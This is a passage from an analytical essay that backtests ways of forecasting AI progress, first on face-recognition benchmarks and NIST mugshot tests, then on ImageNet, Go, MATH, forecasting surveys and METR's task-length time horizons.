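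The expert statement is less independent of the NIST record than it looks, because Acquisti took the rate from Phillips, who in a 2011 article credited government tests and challenge problems with a more than hundredfold improvement. The statement is therefore another long-run trend, with an earlier starting point. Choosing a slower average helped Acquisti when the forecast started in 2010, because it allowed for a period of little progress.

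Other experts made fewer claims that can be scored. Jain expected significant gains in video by 2018 but gave no number, and thought that better cameras and 3-D portraits would produce them. Phillips and colleagues wrote in 2011 that recognising faces in unconstrained pictures was still a research challenge, which was a reasonable description at the time but does not imply a date for solving it.

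This method gives no forecast at the 2010 cut-off, because Acquisti had not yet testified and NIST's reports described past gains without projecting future ones.

### Early signs

Early signs don't show how fast progress will be, so a forecaster has to combine them with a trend. The simplest way is to extend the recent trend and assume that face recognition would also get the one-off gain AlexNet brought to ImageNet, a 37% cut in errors. That gives an error rate of 1.3% on LFW in mid-2015, which scores 1.9, the best on that benchmark. On the mugshots it gives 1.7%, which scores 2.9.

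With only public NIST figures, the extra cut makes the forecast worse. The recent trend already gave a miss rate that was too low, and cutting it by another 37% lowers the forecast to 0.06%, for a score of 2.0.

The early signs correctly suggested that neural networks would cause the jump, but gave the wrong date. A forecaster who plotted neural networks' own scores on LFW would have expected them to reach the Face++ result in the autumn of 2017, three and a half years late. Someone who trusted the ImageNet result more might have guessed a year or two, but no calculation supports that guess. At the end of 2010, before the ImageNet result, there was too little evidence for a forecast.

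### The base rate of discontinuities

A forecaster can also ignore the details of face verification and ask how often technologies jump. AI Impacts started publishing cases in 2015 and finished its main study in 2020, so nobody had its rates in 2013. But the clearest jumps it found date from about 2650 BC (an Egyptian pyramid) to 1987 (a superconductor), so a forecaster could have done the same research before the cut-off.

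*Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) covers 37 technological trends (38 in the final count). Ten events each brought more than a century of progress at the old rate and stood clearly outside the earlier trend. They include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, and nuclear weapons. At least one such jump appears in 32% of the trends. On average, such jumps occurred about once per thousand years of a trend and made up 1.4% of new data points.

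These rates are probably too high for an ordinary technology, because AI Impacts mostly looked at cases that seemed likely to contain a jump. It calls its figures a loose upper bound for that reason. Some of the rates could also be too low, because AI Impacts studied some trends for only part of their history.

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid selecting for jumps by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about them. He read briefly about each technology and used his own judgement. He found a discontinuity in 19, a possible one in 13 and probably none in 18. He called the discontinuity "big" in 12 cases, or 24% of the 50.

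His threshold was looser than AI Impacts', and he guessed that about a third of his big jumps would pass the stricter test, which leaves 4 of the 50, or 8%. AI Impacts had investigated eight of the same technologies and confirmed a jump in three, which gives the guess some support. From the dates of his cases, he estimated that a technology that will jump at some point has roughly a 1% chance of doing so each year, so a technology picked at random has about a 0.1% chance. His method replaces one bias with another, because someone who is interested in jumps and works from encyclopedia entries may see too many jumps.

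The table shows the probability of a jump after the end of 2013 that these rates imply. Converting the rate per data point requires an assumption about how often new records appear. LFW had five new records in the four years to October 2013, or 1.25 a year.

| Rate used | By June 2015 | By June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 0.1% a year | 0.15% | 0.45% |
| AI Impacts, 1.4% per new record | 2.6% | 7.6% |
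| Sempere, strict jumps, 0.1% a year | 0.15% | 0.45% |
| Sempere, "big" jumps, 24% of technologies at 1% a year | 0.4% | 1.1% |

AI Impacts' two rates differ so much because its trends include centuries in which very little happened. Researchers beat a benchmark like LFW every few months, so it is a poor match for a list of the world's tallest buildings, and the rate per record makes more sense here. LFW had ten new records by mid-2015, and at 1.4% each the chance of a jump would have been 13%, though a forecaster could not have known that the records would come so fast.

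The rates per record and per year are for jumps equal to a century or more of progress. AI Impacts also counted clear jumps of ten years or more, and found 20, compared with 14 of a century or more. Raising the rate in proportion, to about 2% per record, gives a probability of roughly 4% for a jump of ten years or more by June 2015 and 11% by June 2018.

None of these probabilities would have moved the forecast far from the trend. Someone who put the chance of a jump at 3% would still have predicted that the trend would most likely continue, so the base rate gets the same score for size as the recent trend.

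It did fairly well as a forecast of jumps. LFW had no ten-year discontinuity, YouTube Faces had a doubtful one, and the NIST mugshots had a large one only when measured against the slow pace of progress from 2010 to 2013.

Progress on LFW changed slope, and AI Impacts' material contains more information about such changes than its headline rates suggest. By Grace's quick count, the pace of progress changed abruptly at some point in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 such a change came together with a discontinuity. A forecaster who knew this would have thought a change of slope much more likely over the life of the benchmark than a sudden jump equal to a century of progress at the earlier rate. But the count doesn't include a yearly rate, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a change was before 2015.

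Some of Grace's other patterns would have raised the forecast, and others would have lowered it. All ten trends that sometimes looked like a straight line and sometimes like an exponential had discontinuities, while the 20 that kept one shape were about half as likely to have any. LFW before 2014 fitted both shapes about equally well, which is a reason to raise the odds of a jump. But neither of the study's two AI trends, chess ratings and ImageNet, had a substantial discontinuity.

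Here are the forecasts together, with the NIST column starting from the 4.1% of October 2013.

| Method | LFW, mid-2015 (actual 0.35%) | Score | NIST, June 2018 (actual 0.23%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.67% | 3.4 | 4.1% | 4.2 |
| Recent trend, alone or with the base rate | 2.0% | 2.5 | 2.7% | 3.5 |
| Long-run NIST trend | 1.5% | 2.1 | 0.35% | 0.6 |
| Expert statement (Acquisti) | 2.1% | 2.6 | 0.81% | 1.8 |
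| Early signs | 1.3% | 1.9 | 1.7% | 2.9 |

All of these forecasts were too high. On LFW even the best was more than three and a half times the actual error.

### Did hindsight pick the long-run trend?

The long-run trend predicted the mugshot results so well that there is reason to suspect it was chosen to fit them. NIST's record goes back to 1993, and the rate of improvement depends on which years are used. In May 2007, Jackson reported the 1993 and 1997 results, and MIT Technology Review reported a hundredfold improvement since 1995. The table applies the rate from each possible choice of years to the October 2013 figure of 4.1%.

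| Period used | Halving time | Forecast for June 2018 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–2010 | 2.1 years | 0.89% | 1.9 |
| 1995–2006, as reported in the press | 1.7 years | 0.58% | 1.3 |
| 1997–2010 | 1.7 years | 0.64% | 1.5 |
| 2002–2010 | 1.3 years | 0.35% | 0.6 |
| 2006–2010 | 1.3 years | 0.33% | 0.5 |
| NIST's rounded summary, tenfold every four years | 1.2 years | 0.28% | 0.3 |
| 2002–2013, visa series joined to NEC's mugshot gain | 1.8 years | 0.67% | 1.5 |
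| 2010–2013, NEC's mugshot gain alone | 7.6 years | 2.7% | 3.5 |

Every choice except the last scores below 2, so the general finding that a long average beat the latest interval doesn't depend on a lucky starting year. NIST also used the same photographs from 2002 to 2010, which is a good reason to prefer that period regardless of the outcome. The trend was easy to find, since NIST put it in the executive summary of a report first published in June 2010, and Acquisti repeated the slower version to senators two years later.

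The weaker point is the step from visa photographs to mugshots. A forecaster had to assume that the error rate would fall at the same pace on both, although it was about thirteen times higher on mugshots. In the 2010 test, according to Phillips and colleagues, the best verification result at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 was 3.8% of genuine pairs rejected for mugshots and 0.3% for visa photographs.

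The same chapter contains evidence against that assumption, in its results for pictures of a person taken more than a year apart. The best systems failed to rank the right person first in 48% of these searches in the 1996–97 tests and in 36% in a 2000 test. At that pace the error would halve only about every eight years. If a forecaster had taken this as the long-run trend for difficult photographs, the forecast for 2018 would have been as bad as the one based on the recent trend.

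The 2002–2010 pace also failed both before and after the period on which it scored so well. Extending it from the 8% miss rate of 2010 gives 1.2% for October 2013. The actual rate was 4.1%, so the forecast scored 1.8, worse than the 1.0 for a forecast of no change. *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition* (Klare 2025), a talk by a researcher at the supplier ROC, compared the ten best algorithms of the previous three years with the ten best older ones. Accuracy on mugshots was largely unchanged, and the error in matching visa and border photographs had fallen about 1.5-fold. A halving every 1.3 years would have meant an almost fivefold fall, so the trend missed by 2.3 halvings on mugshots and 1.7 on border photographs. Unusable pictures and wrong labels may explain the flat mugshot scores, but they are a less obvious explanation for the border results.

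A near-perfect forecast is also easy to build with hindsight. Applying the 37% ImageNet cut to the long-run trend instead of the recent one gives a 2018 forecast of 0.22%, against an actual 0.23%, but nobody had a reason to combine those two numbers in 2013. A forecaster who was unsure which trend to believe, and took the geometric mean of the long-run and recent forecasts, would have predicted about 1% and scored 2.1. That score is probably the fairest measure of how well someone who had seen the 2013 results could have forecast from NIST's record.

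The LFW series also has a hindsight problem, though a smaller one. In 2014, after the cut-off, Learned-Miller and colleagues created the category for systems trained on labelled faces from outside LFW. A forecaster using the 2013 results page might have pooled all entries, which would have given a halving time of 2.7 years, a forecast of 2.4% and a score of 2.8 instead of 2.5.

### One switch is one data point

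LFW and the NIST mugshots measure the same change, since the same kind of network lowered the error on both. The second cut-off doesn't add another case either, because the forecasts made from it are of the same event, only further in advance. With several methods and one event, one method was bound to come first, and its lead may be a poor guide to how well it would forecast the next event.

The ranking of the methods is sensitive to small changes in the test. NIST also reported the miss rate at a strict threshold, which fell from 9.7% to 1.6% between 2013 and 2018. On that measure Acquisti's two-year rule does better, giving 1.9% and scoring 0.3, while the long-run trend gives 0.84% and scores 0.9. The rule also does better on the rank-one measure when the forecast starts from the public figure for 2010. If that figure had been the 5% that NIST gave for 2010 in its 2018 press release, the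 rule would have scored 0.3 and the long-run trend 1.9.

Some differences are too large for such choices to explain. The no-change method did worst for both outcomes at both cut-offs. On LFW, every method's forecast from the main cut-off missed by more than 1.8 halvings. Even if the order of the methods means little, the size of these errors gives a rough idea of how wide a forecaster's margin of error should be when a new technique may be about to arrive.

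Having only one case is a bigger problem for scoring the base rate than for scoring the other methods. If there is no jump, forecasts of a 3% chance and an 8% chance both look reasonable, and telling them apart would take on the order of a hundred benchmarks.

### Getting the size right for the wrong reason

A forecaster using the long-run trend could have predicted the 2018 miss rate to within a factor of 1.6 while wrongly expecting steady progress. According to Grother and colleagues, the gains came from the "wholesale replacement" of the old algorithms with convolutional networks, after a period of modest improvements.

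How much this matters depends on why someone wants the forecast. An agency planning in 2013 to buy search software in 2018 mainly needed to know how accurate it would be, and a factor of 1.6 is close enough for most decisions. An agency that already owned a system also needed to know whether a change of approach would make it obsolete within a few years, which a smooth curve can't show. Grother and colleagues advised buyers to find out whether their installed software was older than the new prototypes and to ask suppliers for newer versions.

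Identifying the cause of a jump also matters, because it helps people anticipate the next one. Someone who believed the long-run trend had nothing in particular to watch, but someone who had followed the ImageNet result knew to look for a large network trained to name people from a very large set of photographs. That person could have revised the forecast within weeks of the Face++ and DeepFace papers. Their forecast at the end of 2013 would still have been quite wrong about the size of the jump.

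An early-signs forecaster could reply that knowing the cause is worth more than an accurate number, because it improves later forecasts. That is probably true over a few months, but it is hard to show from this case. The cause became obvious in June 2014, and by then two-thirds of the fall in LFW error up to mid-2015, measured in halvings, had already happened.

### The ranking

The final table ranks the methods by their average score on the two outcomes, where lower is better. The first column of scores uses NIST's October 2013 result. The second uses only figures that were public by the end of 2013, and the third moves the cut-off back to the end of 2010. For LFW at the earlier cut-off, the recent trend is based on the best error under any rules, which fell from 21.53% at the end of 2008 to 10.50% at the end of 2010, halving every 1.9 years. Extending this trend to mid-2015 gives 2.1%,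 almost the same as the method gives with the end-of-2013 cut-off.

The long-run trend comes first in all three columns, but its lead almost disappears when the forecaster has only public figures. In that column, all the methods except "no change" are within 0.3 halvings of each other. None of them passes the timing test, and only "early signs" passes the test on cause.

| Method | 2013 cut-off, with NIST's October 2013 result | 2013 cut-off, public figures only | 2010 cut-off | Timing of the speed-up | Cause |
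|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run NIST trend | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.3 | No date | None |
| Expert statements | 2.2 | 1.8 | No forecast | Gains "within five years" (Jain) | Wrong: cameras and 3-D portraits |
| Early signs | 2.4 | 1.9 | No forecast | About three years late | Right: neural networks |
| Recent trend | 3.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | No date | None |
| Base rate added to the recent trend | 3.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | A small chance each year | None |
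| No change | 3.8 | 4.3 | 5.0 | No date | None |

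## How to test the result on other AI benchmarks

The long-run NIST trend came first in the backtest on faces, but the backtest covered only one event, so the ranking needs checking on other benchmarks.

The choice of benchmarks matters as much as the scoring. People remember ImageNet, Go and mathematics tests because the results surprised them, so testing on these cases makes every method look worse than it usually is. A set of questions fixed in advance, such as a forecasting survey, avoids this problem, and several surveys now have results.

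The scoring also needs a small change. Counting halvings of the error works when errors are small, as they were on faces. Many newer benchmarks start near 0%, where going from 5% to 10% accuracy barely changes the error. The odds, p / (1 − p) for an accuracy *p*, work at both ends:

distance = |log₂(odds of the forecast / odds of the result)|

When accuracy is near 100%, the odds double each time the error halves, so the distance matches the score used for faces. When accuracy is near 0%, the odds double each time the accuracy doubles.

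### Three surprises

The winning error rate on ImageNet fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011. At that pace it would have reached 23.6% in 2012, but AlexNet reached 16.4%. There is no well-known numerical forecast by experts to compare with the trend. The initial jump was again smaller than the gain from the faster progress that followed. At the 2010 to 2011 pace, the error would have halved about every eight years, but from 2012 to 2015 it halved about every 16 months, reaching 3.6%.

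For Go programs, the handicap can take the place of an error rate. It is the number of extra stones a weaker player puts on the board before play starts. In August 2008 a program beat a professional with a nine-stone handicap, and in March 2012 another won with four. In March 2014 the best programs still needed four. The handicap had fallen by five stones in 5.6 years, and at that rate a program would have won on equal terms in the autumn of 2018. AlphaGo, built by Google's DeepMind, did so in October 2015, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one.

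In Go, one expert forecast the date better than the trend did, and another did worse. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chess computer Deep Blue, wrote in 2007 that a machine of world-champion strength was possible within ten years. He was right about the date but expected the machine to rely on brute-force search. Rémi Coulom, whose program Crazy Stone was among the best, guessed in 2014 that it would take about ten more years, and added that he didn't like making predictions. The trend's forecast was three years too late and Coulom's about eight. The trend is rough because it is based on only a few exhibition games.

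In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks, with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. One was MATH, a set of school mathematics competition problems on which the best score was then about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. The second figure surprised Steinhardt, who doubted that his own range would have reached 50%. By the end of June 2022 a Google language model had scored 50.3%.

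The one-year forecast was too low by 2.8 doublings of the odds, and a forecast of no change would have been too low by 3.8. There was no trend to extend, because the only earlier results came from two language models tested when the benchmark appeared. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, the forecasters expected 57% and the result was 67.5%. They also underestimated progress in video recognition. They overestimated it only on a test of labelling images that had been deliberately altered to cause errors.

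### Contests with more forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test from June to October 2022, a tournament on long-term risks with 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, people with proven records in forecasting contests, and others were experts in the subjects. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions now have answers, and the two groups were about equally accurate overall but differed on AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the outcome that occurred.

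| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY, questions on long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Experts gave these outcomes about two and a half times as much probability on average, but still thought each one unlikely. These benchmarks all measure much the same ability, so the four rows are closer to one independent surprise than to four.

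Forecasters did better in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed a survey of 421 people who had predicted what the best scores would be at the end of that year. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Benchmark | Score when asked | Median forecast | Result | Distance of forecast | Distance of "no change" |
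|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Cybench, security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.0 | 5.1 |

A fifth benchmark, RE-Bench, has open-ended machine learning problems, and a score of 1 is the level of human experts. The median forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13.

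Measuring progress from the scores at the start of the survey makes the forecasts look better than they were. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the score on FrontierMath from 2% to about 25% and on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7%. Measured from 71.7%, a forecast of no change on SWE-bench would have been slightly closer to the eventual result than the median forecast. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was well below the eventual result before o3 and somewhat above it just after, because forecasters who had seen the jump extrapolated too far from it.

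Cybench provides the best evidence about trends, and it supports extrapolating them. Epoch AI's analyst read the reasons some respondents gave and suspected that they had gone wrong partly by focusing on the benchmark's difficulty instead of extrapolating from its existing scores. These respondents also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking.

The survey also asked for ranges that should contain the truth 80% of the time. The ranges were well calibrated on the five benchmarks, where they contained the truth 70% to 87% of the time. For the combined revenue of three AI companies, they contained it 58% of the time, and the median forecast of $16 billion was about half the actual $30.4 billion. As with faces, accuracy on a benchmark was a poor guide to real-world use.

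Another case compares a trend with forecasts by named people. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute noted that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to match top human forecasters in 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen in one to two. Extending the trend in scores on the institute's own benchmark put parity around the end of 2026. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in 2026 that AI had probably caught up, so the trend and Cowen were both about right.

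### METR's measure of task length

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, publishes the most closely watched trend in AI, and it raises the same question as faces did in 2014: did the slope change, or did one model jump? Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, described the method. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take a person between one second and 30 hours, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. AI agents then tried each task about eight times. For each agent the researchers fitted

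p = σ(β (log h − log t))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's "time horizon", *h*, is the task length, measured in human time, at which its chance of success is 50%. It measures how hard a task the agent can do, and the agent usually finishes much faster than a person.

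The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 and 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. Horizons at 80% success are four to six times shorter, or roughly 22 minutes for o3. By the same curve, o3 has about a one-in-five chance of completing an eight-hour task. An hour on this scale is an hour of work for a professional new to the project, and these newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers.

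Estimates of the doubling time have shortened.

| Models covered | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240) | Kwa and colleagues |
| 2024 only | 143 days | Kwa and colleagues |
| 2024 only | 185 days | ryan_greenblatt |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | ryan_greenblatt |

The last two rows come from ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). The two figures for 2024 differ by six weeks, so a slope measured over one year depends heavily on a few models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of press coverage, gave a doubling time of four months.

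Kwa and colleagues found o3 further above the long-run line than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). That could have been a jump or the start of a steeper line, and results from the next models suggested the latter. AI Impacts' procedure gives a similar answer for the largest recent step. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. That is 1.3 doublings, or nearly nine months of progress at the old rate, so Opus 4.6 came about six months early. METR's 95% interval for it runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and even 66 hours would put it less than two years ahead. The slope also changed less than it did for face verification. The doubling time fell by about a third from the long-run figure to the 2025 one, while the halving time on LFW fell by more than three quarters.

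### How far to trust the slope

The slope of the trend is more reliable than any single point on it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend to include uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but an error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

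Equal multiples of a time horizon may not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed much of the 2-to-30-minute range in 2023 and 2024, which may explain part of the apparent speed-up in those years. It can't explain the fast growth since then, because horizons were already past 30 minutes.

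METR's benchmark also began to saturate, as LFW had by 2015. METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake in the fitting had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. In May 2026 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Saturation flattened scores on LFW, but on METR's benchmark the margins of error widened sharply. Understanding AI reported that METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy".

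That ceiling makes one of the best recent forecasts hard to score. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey and now works at METR, forecast a median horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. She recalled in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. After Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February, she raised her guess to over 100.

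Extending the 135-day pace of 2025 from Opus 4.5 gives about 39 hours. If Cotra's later guess is closer to the truth, the recent trend forecasts better than the long-run trend here, the opposite of the result on NIST's mugshots. A plausible reason is that NIST's long-run trend included the fast years from 2002 to 2010 and its recent trend covered a slow period, while METR's recent years are its fastest. A rule such as "use the fastest pace the field has kept up for several years" would have worked well on both, but anyone who proposes it now already knows the results.

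In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks to the measure. Progress on tasks that a program can check was still exponential, according to Newsroom America. Models were weaker where success needs judgement. METR's staff graded tests of AI that the models had designed and found none useful, although the newest models had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

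The main dispute is whether the slope carries over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from a general index of AI ability with those companies report for their own staff's tasks. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Face systems showed the same kind of gap between LFW and real identity checks, but errors on harder face tests later fell quickly too, so a gap in level is weak evidence about the speed of progress. Naam's stronger point is that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply, though four months of data from one company are too little to settle the dispute.

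### What recurs from the face case

The feature these jumps share most often is a method brought in from another field. Convolutional networks came to face verification from general image recognition, and AlphaGo used them to process the Go board. Language models built to predict text later set the records in mathematics. In each case, the early sign appeared outside the benchmark.

Growth in data and spending also recurs, though it doesn't guarantee a jump. Ryan Greenblatt thought much larger training runs might bring eight-hour horizons by August 2025. The runs happened, but progress was only somewhat faster than before.

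Benchmarks now saturate much sooner than LFW, which lasted about eight years. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, found that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. By then there may be too few data points to fit a long-run trend. METR addresses this by measuring tasks in human working time, a unit that can still be used when the tasks change, just as NIST kept using error rates when its photographs changed. As with NIST's photographs, there is a risk that the new tasks differ from the old ones in more than length.

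Today's models are general, so gains on several benchmarks may come from a single advance. In 2014 a better face system improved only face recognition, but in late 2024 o3 set records in software and mathematics at once. Kwa and colleagues found that different models' successes on the tasks they tested were strongly correlated, at about 0.73. A test of forecasting methods should therefore count changes in AI methods rather than benchmarks. Counted that way, the cases here add perhaps four or five to the one from face verification.

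Releases are also much closer together now. LFW records before 2014 came months apart and NIST's mugshot tests years apart, while Opus 4.6 followed its predecessor by ten weeks. The 2025 survey's reference scores needed updating a few weeks after it opened, so a backtest on current models needs a cut-off fixed to the day and a record of which scores each forecaster had seen.

Face recognition software also did nothing to speed up research on face recognition, whereas AI models now write code and run experiments for the companies that build them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities have recently advanced about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution probably explains most of the gain. If so, past slopes will tend to be too low for forecasting,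 and nothing in the face record could reveal this. The evidence is hard to check, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.
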